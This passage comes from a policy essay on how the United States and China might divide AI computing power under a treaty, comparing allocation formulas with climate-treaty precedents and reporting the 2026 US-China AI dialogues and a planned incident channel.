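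The rule that lets China grow to the world average per person comes closest to the terms China has had in climate and ozone treaties. Americans would recognise the arrangement from Kyoto, and senators who remember the Byrd-Hagel vote would ask why China may add chips while American companies switch theirs off. The best answer to that complaint is the fixed end point, which would leave the United States with nearly four times China's amount. China's difficulty would be status, because claiming the extra room would mean presenting itself as a developing country in a technology where it wants to be one of two leading powers.

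Convergence would commit a future American president to letting China overtake the United States in computing power. Leaders sometimes accept obligations that fall on their successors, and the United States would give up little at first. But if both governments think the next five years will decide who leads in AI, China's gains would come too late to matter, which could lead American officials to accept the rule and Chinese officials to refuse it.

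Washington and Beijing would both reject a rule that gave every state the same amount of computing power under a worldwide ceiling, because they would lose nearly all their chips. They could easily accept a treaty that let each state set its own ceiling, because neither would have to give anything up, but for the same reason such a treaty would do little to limit AI.

### What the two governments have actually discussed

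The official talks have been about accidents. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's Commerce Ministry, the first AI dialogue was held in September as part of a round of trade talks in the United States. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it.

Wang links the dialogue to a CNN report, published two days earlier, that an AI system had wrongly concluded a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst stopped them. Wang infers the connection from the dates, and neither government has confirmed it. It would explain why the two sides agreed so quickly on an incident channel.

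At the end of Xi's visit the two sides agreed to set up that channel and to hold another round in November on the risks and benefits of AI, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. They did not agree on a name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". China's statement kept the usual term, and its foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" (*US-China AI hotline?*, Mint). More seriously, Wang reports that the two sides had not agreed who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and that China was insisting on reciprocity so that the United States could not define the terms alone.

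Wang also reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip export controls were not on the agenda. That excluded computing power, which a compute ceiling would divide. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two countries would go on competing but should share methods for testing AI systems and set up a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents.

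Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it. Trump had meanwhile declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but he also said in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful".

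Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. By early December neither government appeared to have published any results or confirmed that the dialogue took place. The known results from the autumn are therefore a planned incident channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions, neither of which required a country to give up any chips.

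More ambitious suggestions for the talks have also avoided quantities. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Gilad Abiri, 2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such a duty would be the same for every developer, so, like a per-run threshold, it would not require the two governments to agree on shares.

### The roles reversed

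When the climate talks began, the United States was the largest emitter and China was asking for room to grow. In 1990 the United States emitted about twice as much carbon dioxide from fuel as China. By 2024, according to the Global Carbon Project, China emitted about two and a half times as much as the United States. The United States now leads in AI computing as it once led in emissions, but by a much wider margin. The next table compares each country's share of emissions and AI computing with its share on the measures that a formula might use.

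| Share of the world total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute, by owner, end of 2025 | 78% | 5.5% |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, 2024 | 13% | 32% |
| Population, 2025 | 4% | 17% |
| GDP at market prices, 2025 | 27% | 17% |
| GDP at purchasing power parity, 2025 | 15% | 20% |

For compute, grandfathering favours the United States and equal shares per person favour China. For emissions, grandfathering now favours China. Equal shares per person would hurt both countries, because China emits nearly twice the world average per person and the United States about three times. Of the equity rules, only one that counts emissions over many decades still clearly favours China, since the United States has produced about a quarter of all fossil carbon dioxide since 1850 and China about 15 per cent.

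Chinese research institutes replaced the equal allowances of the Kyoto talks with cumulative quotas after the country's emissions per person had risen above the world average. The timing does not prove a change of motive, because there is a good independent reason to count past emissions. But the 2035 target that Xi announced in September 2025 uses neither measure. It promises to cut China's net emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak, so it is set relative to the country's own past emissions. China would have to cut its emissions by almost half to get down to its population's share of present world emissions.

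The American record is harder to classify. The Senate and President Bush both objected to exempting developing countries from Kyoto's limits. By the same argument, that a treaty must bind the countries that matter most, a limit on compute would have to bind the United States first. Instead, the United States wants binding limits on China's access to chips and none on its own holdings. Changed interests can't fully explain this shift, because the United States is also leaving the climate agreements even though China now emits far more. The Trump administration seems to object to international limits as such, whichever country they would favour.

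An American official could deny any inconsistency. Emissions are harmful wherever they come from, so a country that emits more ought to cut more. But the official may believe that American chips make the world safer, in which case holding many of them creates no similar duty to cut. Chinese officials don't trust the United States with the chips, so this argument wouldn't persuade them.

Beijing condemns export controls on technology it needs, such as chips, but restricts its own exports of rare earths and other minerals for which it is the dominant supplier. According to Gulf News, it has also proposed controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. China could defend the mineral controls as retaliation, since it imposed the rare earth curbs in response to American tariffs. Still, a government that uses a supply advantage in this way would probably not share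 out compute equally if it came to hold most of it.

There are exceptions on both sides, such as the Senate's vote for the Kigali Amendment and China's promise not to seek new special treatment at the World Trade Organization. Both concessions were fairly easy to make, since American chemical companies supported Kigali and China kept the privileges it already had.

In principle, the reversal could help negotiators, because using one formula for both emissions and compute would give each country a larger share of one and a smaller share of the other. Sharing out both in proportion to GDP at market prices would raise the American share of emissions from 13 to 27 per cent and cut its share of compute from 78 to 27 per cent. China's share of emissions would fall from 32 to 17 per cent, and its share of compute would rise from 5.5 to 17 per cent. Nobody appears to have proposed such a trade, and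 the United States would now gain almost nothing from a larger share of emissions, because its government is leaving the climate treaties and accepts no limit on its emissions.
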